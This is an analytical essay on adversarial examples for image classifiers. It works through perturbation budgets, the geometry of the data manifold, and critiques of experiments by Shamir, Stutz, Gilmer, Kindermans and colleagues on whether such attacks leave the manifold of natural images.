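A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The margin, M, is the score of the true label minus the highest score among the other labels, so the classifier is wrong when M is below zero. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to the pixel values. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about g · δ, so the attacker looks for the shortest δ for which g · δ = −M.

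For the L2 norm, the shortest δ points directly against g, and the distance to the boundary is about

M / ‖g‖₂

For the L∞ norm, the attacker moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of its derivative. The margin then falls by ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The distance becomes

M / ‖g‖₁

The L∞ version of the rule comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. For a linear classifier, their εmn is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extends the rule to other norms and to any differentiable classifier. To first order, an L2 attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L2 norm of the loss gradient.

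Suppose that, for a CIFAR-10 image, g has an L2 norm of 1 and its 3,072 entries all have the same magnitude. Each entry then has magnitude 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, and the L1 norm is about 55.4. A sign step of 8/255 moves the margin by 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, while a random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 typically moves it by only about 0.03. If the margin is 1, the sign step reaches the boundary when ε is about 4.6/255, but a random pattern would typically have to change each pixel by the full range from black to white. Equal magnitudes are the best case for the attacker. With Gaussian entries and the same L2 norm, the sign step of 8/255 would move the margin by about 1.39.

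A large gradient alone doesn't mean the boundary is close. Multiplying all the output scores by ten makes both the margin and its gradient ten times larger, but it doesn't move the boundary.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well the linear approximation describes real networks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with several methods and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The share of images that changed label depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, regardless of the training method. Their budget was 0.5% of the brightness range, about 1.3 levels out of 255, so the result is weak evidence about budgets of 8/255, where the gradient can change more along the way.

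They also found that, during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but it severely reduced robustness. The boundary can therefore be closer to new images than one would expect from measurements on the training set.

### Larger images

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect of a sign step to grow in proportion to the number of pixel values, n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this rate to √n, because standard initial weights shrink as 1/√n. They proved the result for untrained networks of many common designs. To test whether it also held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew as √n, but strong adversarial training removed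 this growth.

This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who found that enlarging digits made a linear classifier no easier to fool. The size of the weights may explain the difference. When one pixel becomes four, a classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight, which leaves the L1 norm unchanged. A penalty on squared weights favours this even split. Standard initialization only halves each weight, so the four add up to twice the original L1 norm. Size alone does not make images easier to attack, but ordinary training does little to undo the effect of the initial weights.

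### How far a step leaves the natural images

How large a perturbation can be before it looks unrealistic depends on its direction. Suppose an image on the CIFAR-10 manifold moves in a random direction by an L2 distance of 1.74, the length of the 8/255 sign step. If the manifold has 128 dimensions, the tangent part of the step is √(128/3,072) × 1.74, or 0.36. The squared lengths of the tangent and normal parts add up to the squared length of the step, so the normal part is 1.70. A step twice as long ends 3.41 from the tangent plane.

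A real loss gradient is not random, and measurements of its angle to the manifold vary, but the result depends little on that angle. Even if half of the step's length lay along the manifold, the normal part would be 1.51.

A step in a tangent direction leaves the manifold only because the manifold curves. On a sphere of radius R, moving a distance s along the tangent ends at a height of

√(R² + s²) − R ≈ s² / (2R)

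above the surface. With R = 10, a value chosen only for illustration, a tangent step of 1.74 ends 0.15 above the surface. A step a tenth as long ends 0.0015 above it, a hundred times closer. Shortening a normal step to a tenth brings it only ten times closer. The stricter the demand for realism, the greater the advantage of tangent directions.

The advantage disappears when s is no longer small compared with R. With R = 1, the same tangent step of 1.74 ends a full unit away from the manifold. Shamir and colleagues expect the image manifold to be fairly benign, because image compression works mainly by removing high spatial frequencies and exploiting regularities in small patches. However, this expectation does not include a value for the curvature.

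Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe two shifted or rotated images of 32 by 32 pixels that still look like the originals, although the L2 distance is at least 15.8. The original and the transformed image are both natural, but the images on the straight line between them look like double exposures, so a large change has to follow a curve to stay within natural images.

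### The budget as a substitute for realism

An attacker who cares about realism could choose δ to maximise

L(x + δ) − λ · C(x + δ)

Here C measures how unrealistic the picture is, and λ is the weight on C. Since nobody has a formula for C, attackers usually maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε instead.

The budget can replace C because the original image is on the manifold. The perturbed image cannot be further from the manifold than it is from the original, so an L2 budget of ε limits its distance from the manifold to ε. An L∞ budget of ε limits that distance to ε√n.

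*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes some attacks that enforce the norm limit by clipping and others that subtract a penalty for the perturbation's size. The two approaches are equivalent if the loss is linear near the image. Subtracting (λ/2)‖δ‖₂² from the loss makes ∇L/λ the best perturbation. Its length is ‖∇L‖₂/λ, so setting λ = ‖∇L‖₂/ε gives the same perturbation as an L2 budget of ε.

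A norm penalizes every direction equally, whereas a penalty for leaving the manifold would not. Suppose the penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of the perturbation's normal part plus λ/200 times the squared length of its tangent part. The best perturbation then multiplies the tangent part of the gradient by 100/λ and the normal part by 1/λ. If the gradient has the proportions of a random direction in the CIFAR-10 example, the perturbation is about 21 times longer along the manifold than off it. Under the ordinary L2 norm, it would be almost five times longer off the manifold than along it. Adversarial perturbations therefore look noisy partly because of the gradient and partly because the norm doesn't penalize normal directions more than tangent ones.

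Moving an image along the manifold keeps it natural but can change its true label, for example by turning a cat into a dog. Limiting the perturbation's norm also restricts this movement, so it helps preserve both the true label and the image's naturalness.

Defenders work with the same budget. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as the problem of choosing weights θ that minimise the average of the worst loss within the allowed set S:

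min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the true label and E is the average over images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show what this does when ε is small. Training half on clean and half on perturbed images is then roughly the same as training on clean images with an added penalty of ε/2 times the gradient's norm. In their experiments, the two methods produced nearly identical curves of accuracy and vulnerability. Doubling the budget therefore doubles the penalty on steep slopes, and past a certain point accuracy drops quickly. At that point, they note, people still cannot see many of the perturbations that fool the network. A budget that today's networks can be trained to resist may thus be smaller than one based on human vision.

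### Where the usual budgets come from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified using the L∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on them. Tanay and Griffin call this choice "reasonable but arbitrary", because what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. The argument also supports a limit of about one brightness level per pixel, well below the limits in common use.

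MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has a larger budget because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that each pixel records ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, or ±0.25. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, which the same reasoning covers because rounding each pixel to black or white would remove any change below 0.5. *QShield* (2026) cites the binary pixels as its reason for using larger budgets on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

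The MNIST budget can be too large even for pictures of the same size. FashionMNIST contains 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing, in which differences in shade matter. According to *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020), a perturbation of 0.3 makes them hard to classify even for people.

For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses the same budget, along with 0.3 for MNIST, and *SORA* (2026) justifies 8/255 by its use in earlier work. For TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images, *SORA* lowers the budget to 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing the true labels.

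Judgements differ on what people can see at these budgets. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 perturbations of 16/255 as barely detectable and estimates that people stop recognising the object at about 30/255. These figures are personal impressions, and they fit poorly with the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), where observers spotted over 80% of the images perturbed by 8/255.

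The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, but Corbino calls 16/255 a standard choice for classifiers of that scale. Defences tested at different budgets cannot be compared with each other. Public rankings such as *RobustBench* (2020), which has L∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, therefore give researchers a reason to use the usual budgets, wherever those figures came from.

### The same budget at different resolutions

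If each of an image's n pixel values changes by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 but 12.2 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Pixel values | L∞ budget | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget in the L∞ norm but three and a half times as large in L2. The larger L2 budget does not make the change more visible, because the L2 length of the picture also grows as √n. If the typical pixel value is 0.5, a change of 8/255 in every pixel is about 6% of the picture's length at any resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore suggest scaling L2 budgets with √n, so that the ratio of picture to perturbation stays constant. An L2 budget kept at 1.74 would allow an average change of only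 about 1.1 levels per pixel on ImageNet. For the same reason, an off-manifold distance means little unless it is compared with the length of the picture.

### Equal norms, different pictures

A norm would measure realism well if a small value guaranteed that two pictures looked alike and a large value guaranteed that they looked different. The shifted and rotated pictures show that two pictures can look alike even when the value is large. Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in all, to test whether a small value guarantees that two pictures look alike.

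Each participant named the object or digit in 25 pictures. One group saw originals, and another saw adversarial images that the researchers had tried to keep similar to the originals. A third group saw images within a comparable distance of the originals that were made to mislead people too. A member of the team edited the digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of perceived image quality, to steer the attack towards pictures that looked either more like the original or less like it.

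| Limit on the change | Originals labelled correctly | Made to look similar | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 limits are generous. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual limit of 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times what 8/255 allows. Sharif and colleagues cite the figure of 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who applied it to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, where it is a different amount of change. The studies therefore do not show that people would mislabel pictures at 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. The comparison between the last two columns still holds. At the same L2 distance,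 accuracy was 89% or 57% depending on the form of the change, which the norm does not measure.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) finds two MNIST digits, a 7 and a 9, that are only 3.21 apart in L2. A perturbation of 0.3 in every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4, yet leaves a 7 legible. An L2 budget large enough to allow that noise would also let the attacker turn the 7 into the 9. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows the noise but not the change of digit, because the two digits are 0.996 apart in L∞, almost the maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network up to an L2 distance of 4.5 and say that changes of that size could confuse even people.

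The L1 norm limits the total change and leaves the attacker free to distribute it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed but capped the change to any single pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success while the largest change in a picture fell by a median of 80%. In some ImageNet tests, the capped perturbations also scored as less visible on two learned measures of image similarity, though the study did not check this with human observers.

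Measures closer to human vision than a norm, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), can also fail to match people's judgments of whether an image's content has changed. Sharif and colleagues replaced an actor's face in a photograph with another actor's. The SSIM between the original and edited photographs was 0.95 out of 1, higher than the 0.87 between the original and a noisy copy. An image of a horse and a rotated copy that fooled a classifier but not people had an SSIM of only 0.36.

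### Many small steps

Splitting a large perturbation into many small steps, as projected gradient descent does, does not by itself keep the image natural. Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 takes 100 steps of L2 length 0.174, each with 98% of its length in normal directions. If the steps all point the same way, the image ends about 17 from the manifold, just as it would after one long step. If each step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the image moves only 1.74 in total, but 1.70 of that is still off the manifold. Recomputing the gradient at each step makes the result more natural only if the new gradients lie closer to the manifold.

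Clipping doesn't return the image to the manifold either, because it only keeps the image inside a small cube around its starting point, and most of that cube is off the manifold. In Corbino's test, projected gradient descent took 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255. The result was less rough than with a single sign step, which Corbino attributes to the attack using less than the full budget on some pixels. The noise was still easy to detect, and the network classified the peppers as a maraca with near certainty.

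Small steps do help an attacker who follows the manifold. On the sphere of radius 10, a single tangent step of length 17.4 ends 10 units above the surface. A hundred steps of length 0.174, with the tangent direction recomputed before each one, end only 0.15 above it, because the error in each step shrinks with the square of its length. To do this, the attacker needs to know the tangent directions at every step, and the loss gradient does not give them.

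## Experiments on data whose manifold is known

Nobody can compute the tangent directions of the natural-image manifold, but researchers can generate artificial data whose tangent directions they know. A fixed rule turns each short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and the manifold is the set of all images the rule can produce. If a second rule gives the correct label for each code, the correct label of every image on the manifold is also known.

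They then train an ordinary classifier on these images and attack it. Because the manifold is known, they can split any perturbation into its tangent and normal parts without an autoencoder and restrict the attack to either part. An on-manifold attack changes the latent code and regenerates the image or, if the manifold is flat, removes the normal part of each gradient step. An off-manifold attack removes the tangent part of each step.

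### Lines and planes

Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons on two very small examples, with points of two classes placed along a straight line in a square or on a level plane halfway up a cube. In both cases the decision boundary moved close to the data in the first few passes of training, then bent gently to put each point on its correct side, as their dimpled manifold model predicts. After 200 passes, the gradients at the training points look almost perpendicular to the line or plane in the plots, though the paper does not report any angles for these examples.

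The result is more informative in a three-dimensional cube than it would be for CIFAR-10, where even a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A random direction in the cube has only a 1.5% chance of lying within 10 degrees of the vertical, so near-vertical gradients are unlikely to be an accident.

It is less clear why the perturbations are vertical. Every point on the plane has a height of 0.5, not 0, so training can change the vertical weights. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues assume these weights stay fixed. But the network is so wide that each weight may change very little, so the random vertical slope it had before training could remain.

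Melamed and colleagues tested the role of the initial weights. They placed seven points on a diagonal line through the origin and trained a network with 100 hidden neurons. With standard initial weights, a small step perpendicular to the line crossed the boundary. When they divided the initial weights by three, or added a penalty on large weights, the boundary moved much further away in that direction. A grid of 25 points on a plane in three dimensions gave similar results. In a five-layer network with small initial weights, the boundary ended up almost perpendicular to the line, so the gradient pointed along the line towards points of the other class.

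Their larger tests used 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST digit. One dataset contained random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and the other contained MNIST digits reduced to their 32 leading principal components. They trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller initial weights in the first layer and attacked 200 points from each dataset. Smaller initial weights increased the size of the perturbation needed when the attack was perpendicular to the data subspace or unrestricted, but had almost no effect when the attack stayed inside the subspace.

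The frozen-weights theory predicts exactly this pattern. But the experiment is a weaker test of the dimpled manifold model, because training has little opportunity to build steep slopes where the normal weights are frozen.

"On the manifold" also has a looser meaning in the MNIST version. The 32-dimensional subspace contains all the reduced digits, but also many combinations of components that are not digits. An attack can stay inside the subspace and still produce an unnatural image, or one whose true label has changed.

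### Synthetic letters

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a curved manifold of recognisable images. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter to make images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the images of one letter in one font form a six-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions. The transformation is differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those six numbers.

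They attacked small convolutional networks with projected gradient descent, using an L∞ budget of 0.3 and stopping as soon as the network misclassified the image. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image of the same letter in the same font. The search almost always returned the original image, so the adversarial image's distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. They concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

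A random perturbation would give nearly the same result. On average, only 6/784 of its squared length lies along a six-dimensional surface, so the component perpendicular to the surface has 99.6% of its length. The experiment shows that the perturbations do not follow the manifold, but not that training turned the gradient away from it.

Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the loss gradient points off the manifold. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near an image, small moves in tangent directions don't change the loss, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.

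The argument requires the loss to be exactly constant, not just close to zero. In a two-class network, the loss gradient is the gradient of the score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. This factor shortens the tangent and normal parts equally, so high confidence doesn't change the gradient's angle to the manifold. For example, a classifier can label Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images with high confidence while its gradient points straight from one class to the other.

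Stutz and colleagues looked for errors on the manifold by changing the six numbers instead of the pixels. They found such errors, but with much more difficulty. They then compared networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images reduced both the ordinary test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but barely changed the success rate of pixel attacks. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore behave like other generalisation errors, which are mistakes on new images of the kind the network was trained to recognise.

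Training on the worst-case transformations improved accuracy on new letters, especially when there were few training images. But when trained on adversarial pixel perturbations, the network needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as with normal training to reach the same accuracy.

They repeated the comparison on handwritten characters, clothing and faces, using image generators trained separately on each class to approximate the manifold. On-manifold errors again fell with test error. The relationship was clear for handwritten characters but weaker for clothing, where the generated errors were less like real mistakes. For faces, most of the on-manifold adversarial images did not look very realistic.

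The labels of the synthetic letters are not entirely reliable either. Stutz and colleagues assume that a transformation never changes which letter an image shows, but they rotate letters by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. Some on-manifold errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous images.

### Errors on the manifold itself

An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues on two concentric spheres is the main counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples must leave the manifold. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions, so a point's distance from the centre determines its label. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

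They then attacked the network without leaving the sphere, rescaling the point to its original distance from the centre after each gradient step. This keeps the point on the manifold and preserves its true label. The nearest error they could find was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

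A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors near almost every point. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input and the αᵢ are 500 learned coefficients. The network is right everywhere only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, Gilmer and colleagues obtained a perfect network. With one million training points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients, and for a typical point the errors in them cancel out. An attacker can undo this cancellation by moving the point towards the axes with the wrong coefficients.

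More training didn't necessarily help. When training started from a perfect set of coefficients, the average loss continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps the model had adversarial examples again. Greater confidence on typical points can lower the average loss even if it creates errors on rare ones.

Their bound on the distance to the nearest error is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the share of the inner sphere that the network misclassifies, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With 1% error and 500 dimensions, the average distance can be at most about 0.10. The errors are as far as possible from other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap covering even 1% of the surface extends nearly that far. Three network designs came close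 to this limit in their experiments.

The bound is much weaker for low-dimensional spheres. For a 26-dimensional sphere, it allows an average distance of about 0.45 at the same error rate. The attack also failed to find errors when Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions. If natural images have only a few dozen dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimate, this mechanism may contribute little to adversarial examples for image classifiers.

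Gilmer and colleagues also found that the bound does not hold for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance from the digits to the errors was only 1.3. The network's errors were much closer to the digits than its error rate required.

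A different learning method may avoid the problem even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between points gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. High dimension makes this method more reliable but standard networks harder to train robustly.

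### Curves that cross themselves

The spheres have a clearly defined manifold, but their points are not pictures, so one cannot ask whether a person would notice a change. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, wanted data with a known manifold that people could also interpret. They considered the question too hard to settle on photographs, because lenses and compression alter natural images in many ways and some photographs have no single correct label.

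Kindermans and Staats's Squiggles datasets contain 60 by 60 pixel images, each showing a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code determines 100 points along the curve, and those points determine both the image and its label. The manifold therefore has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images without repeating any.

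| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 98.75% |
| Clean images | Latent code, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Clean images | Pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Images with random noise | Pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 92.84% |

A pixel perturbation of length 0.15 is very hard to see. Distances in pixels and in the latent code are not comparable, but this does not explain the gap, because Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of latent attack and the table shows the result for the strongest.

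Because the true labels were known, the difficulty of each image could be estimated from how far its latent code had to move before the true label changed. Among images that the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. Latent attacks also succeeded mainly on images close to the true boundary that people would find ambiguous. Pixel attacks worked on almost any image, including curves with a large, obvious crossing.

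Accuracy eventually stopped falling as the changes to the latent code grew. Larger changes often added or removed a crossing, which changed the true label, and could then move the curve so far past the boundary that it became easy to classify again. If Kindermans and Staats had kept the original labels, they would have counted many correct answers as errors.

To test whether leaving the manifold causes the pixel errors, they trained another network on images with added random noise, whose typical L2 length was 4.8, 32 times that of the attack. They reason that the noise thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. The new network resisted most of the attacks, and they conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the attacks that originally succeeded. They are probably too confident in this figure, because training on noise also makes a network respond less steeply around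 each image, which would help it resist attacks regardless of what had made the slopes steep.

Noise training also concentrated the perturbations on meaningful parts of the curve, although the off-manifold component still produced most of their effect. A gradient attack was still far more effective than random noise of the same length, so even a thickened manifold contains rare directions in which the network fails.

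Doubling the height and width of the images raised the number of pixels from 3,600 to 14,400 but left the latent code unchanged, which separated the effect of the manifold from that of the surrounding space. Clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. The network nevertheless became more vulnerable to pixel attacks, because the larger images had more directions normal to the manifold.

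### From artificial data to photographs

A random perturbation leaves the manifold much more easily in some of these datasets than in others. The last column below gives the typical share of a random direction's length that is perpendicular to the manifold. The CIFAR-10 row uses the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues.

| Data | Manifold dimensions | Total dimensions | Perpendicular share |
|---|---|---|---|
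| Plane in a cube | 2 | 3 | 58% |
| Concentric spheres | 499 | 500 | 4% |
| 28-dimensional sphere | 28 | 784 | 98% |
| Synthetic letters | 6 | 784 | 99.6% |
| Squiggles | At most 200 | 3,600 | At least 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 (estimate) | 3,072 | 99.6% |

The concentric spheres experiment shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, but a sphere has only one normal direction, so there are few ways to leave it. The synthetic letters and Squiggles have more normal directions, as photographs do, and their errors are mostly off the manifold. Such experiments can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, but not that it is the main one in photographs, because the experimenter chooses the dimension, the curvature and the amount of variation in the normal directions.

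Digits reduced to 32 components have no variation in the other 752 directions, unlike photographs, and this difference matters for frozen weights. The noise training results may not generalise either. Kindermans and Staats note that a similar defence worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on their curves. They expect larger and cleaner photograph collections to make the defence somewhat more effective but not to eliminate adversarial examples.

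Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and two papers from 2026 continue the work on dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the natural images of a class with the full set of images that a network assigns to that class. For a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, the network's set had many times more dimensions than the set of natural images. The paper uses a toy model to show that these extra dimensions can make a network vulnerable to attack.

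In n-dimensional space, a random point at distance R from the origin is typically R√(1 − D/n) away from a flat D-dimensional subspace through the origin. When n is 3,072, this distance is 99.8% of R for a 10-dimensional subspace but only 15% of R for a 3,000-dimensional one. A class region with 3,000 dimensions would therefore pass close to almost every image.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varies the resolution of realistic images, much as Kindermans and Staats did with curves. On one dataset, raising the resolution from 64 to 400 reduced the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the network by a factor of about 15. The same trend appears across several datasets, network designs and defences, even though the classes of realistic images are too localised for bounds like Gilmer and colleagues' to apply. The paper does not establish whether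 the cause is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real images or the properties of neural networks.

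## Measurements on real images

Researchers have to estimate the tangent directions for photographs, although they know them for data they generate themselves. An error in the estimate changes how natural a perturbation appears to be.

### Estimating the tangent directions

Shamir and colleagues approximate the manifold with an autoencoder. Its decoder turns any list of k numbers into an image, so the images it can produce form a surface with at most k dimensions. This surface stands in for the natural-image manifold. To find the tangent directions at a photograph x, they proceed as follows:

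1. Encode x as a code of k numbers, and decode the code to get a reconstruction x′.
2. Add a small amount to the first number in the code, decode again and subtract x′. The difference is a direction in pixel space.
3. Do the same for each of the other numbers, which gives k directions in all.
4. Project the perturbation onto the space that these directions span to get its on-manifold component.

The code has 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. Their measurements on these two datasets cover only correctly classified test images from those classes.

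### Splitting the perturbation

In their first experiment, Shamir and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with projected gradient descent under an L2 budget, stopping as soon as the label changed. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold component, and measured how much of the rise in the wrong label's score, relative to the original label's, came from that component. In a second experiment, they confined the attack to the estimated manifold, or kept it off the manifold, by projecting each gradient step before taking it.

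| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of on-manifold component | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of score change from on-manifold component | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean L2 distance, on-manifold attack | 3.68 (364%) | 1.87 (623%) | 0.849 (570%) |
| Mean L2 distance, off-manifold attack | 1.04 (103%) | 0.305 (101%) | 0.15 (102%) |

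The percentages compare each distance with that of an unrestricted attack, which was about 1.01 for MNIST, 0.30 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.

For CIFAR-10, a ratio of 5.59 means the on-manifold component has 18% of the perturbation's length, compared with 20% for a random vector. The figures are 18% and 15% for ImageNet, and 27% and 14% for MNIST. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations are more perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random vectors are, and the difference is less than two degrees. The dimpled manifold model predicts a preference for normal directions, but these ratios don't show one consistently. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier succeeds on it.

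The perturbation's direction is about as off-manifold as a random one, so the effect per unit of length looks like stronger evidence, because it measures how the network responds. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold part made up 18% of the length but produced only 4% of the score change. Per unit of length, it therefore had less than a quarter of the effect of the off-manifold part. This ratio was about a third on MNIST and a ninth on ImageNet.

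However, most of this difference follows from the ratios. Let g be the gradient of the score change and R the ratio ‖g‖/‖g_on‖, where g_on is the on-manifold component of g. If the scores are linear near the image, the shortest perturbation is a multiple of g. Its on-manifold component then produces

‖g_on‖² / ‖g‖² = 1/R²

of the score change. An attack confined to the manifold follows g_on, where the slope is R times gentler, so it has to go R times as far.

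The measured ratios thus predict on-manifold shares of 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3% for the three datasets, close to the reported 8%, 4% and 2%. They also predict that on-manifold attacks need 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5 times the unrestricted distance, compared with the reported 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70. The gap for CIFAR-10 may come partly from the on-manifold attack's step length of 1.2, which could make it overshoot the boundary by a good part of its average distance of 1.87.

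The three results therefore largely measure the same thing, and a random gradient would have produced similar results. On CIFAR-10, for example, 4.2% of a random gradient's effect would have come from its on-manifold component, and an on-manifold attack would have needed 4.89 times the distance. The on-manifold component has little effect mainly because the estimated manifold has only 128 tangent directions, compared with 2,944 normal ones.

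Dividing the squared length by the number of directions removes this imbalance. The average tangent direction then has about 1.4 times the average normal direction's share of the perturbation's squared length on ImageNet and 3.8 times on MNIST, but only 0.8 times on CIFAR-10.

The experiment still explains why the smallest successful perturbation looks like noise. The slope is several times steeper in the many normal directions combined than in the tangent directions, and an attack that uses no tangent directions has to move only 1% to 3% farther than an unrestricted one. But this could occur even if training had not turned the gradient away from the manifold.

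### How far the reconstructions are from the photographs

The method estimates the tangent directions at the reconstruction x′ and applies them at the photograph x. Shamir and colleagues justify this by the closeness of the two images, but the distances they report are large:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average L2 distance from photograph to reconstruction | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.76 |
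| Longest perturbation allowed in the first experiment | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The reconstruction error is at least 16 times the length of the perturbation on CIFAR-10 and 19 times on ImageNet. If spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an error of 7.88 changes each pixel value by about 36 brightness levels out of 255, while a perturbation of length 0.30 changes each value by 1.4 levels.

The paper also reports mean squared errors of 0.00003 for MNIST and 0.0001 for the other two datasets, which are too small to be consistent with these distances. On the same brightness scale, they would imply typical distances of only 0.15 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet. If these errors are right, the typical distance between an MNIST image and its reconstruction is much shorter than the longest perturbation allowed, but the distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would still exceed it.

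The effect of this error depends on the manifold's curvature, which nobody has measured for these images. On a flat manifold, the tangent directions are the same everywhere, so estimating them at the wrong point does no harm. On a sphere of radius 10, moving 7.88 along the surface turns the direction of travel by 45 degrees.

The autoencoder may also miss some tangent directions. If the decoder cannot reproduce the texture of a shark's skin, for example, no change to the code produces a natural variation in that texture, and the method would count such a variation as off-manifold. The estimated tangent space can also include false directions, since the ImageNet code has 3,584 numbers, far more than the 43 dimensions of the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may overestimate the dimension.

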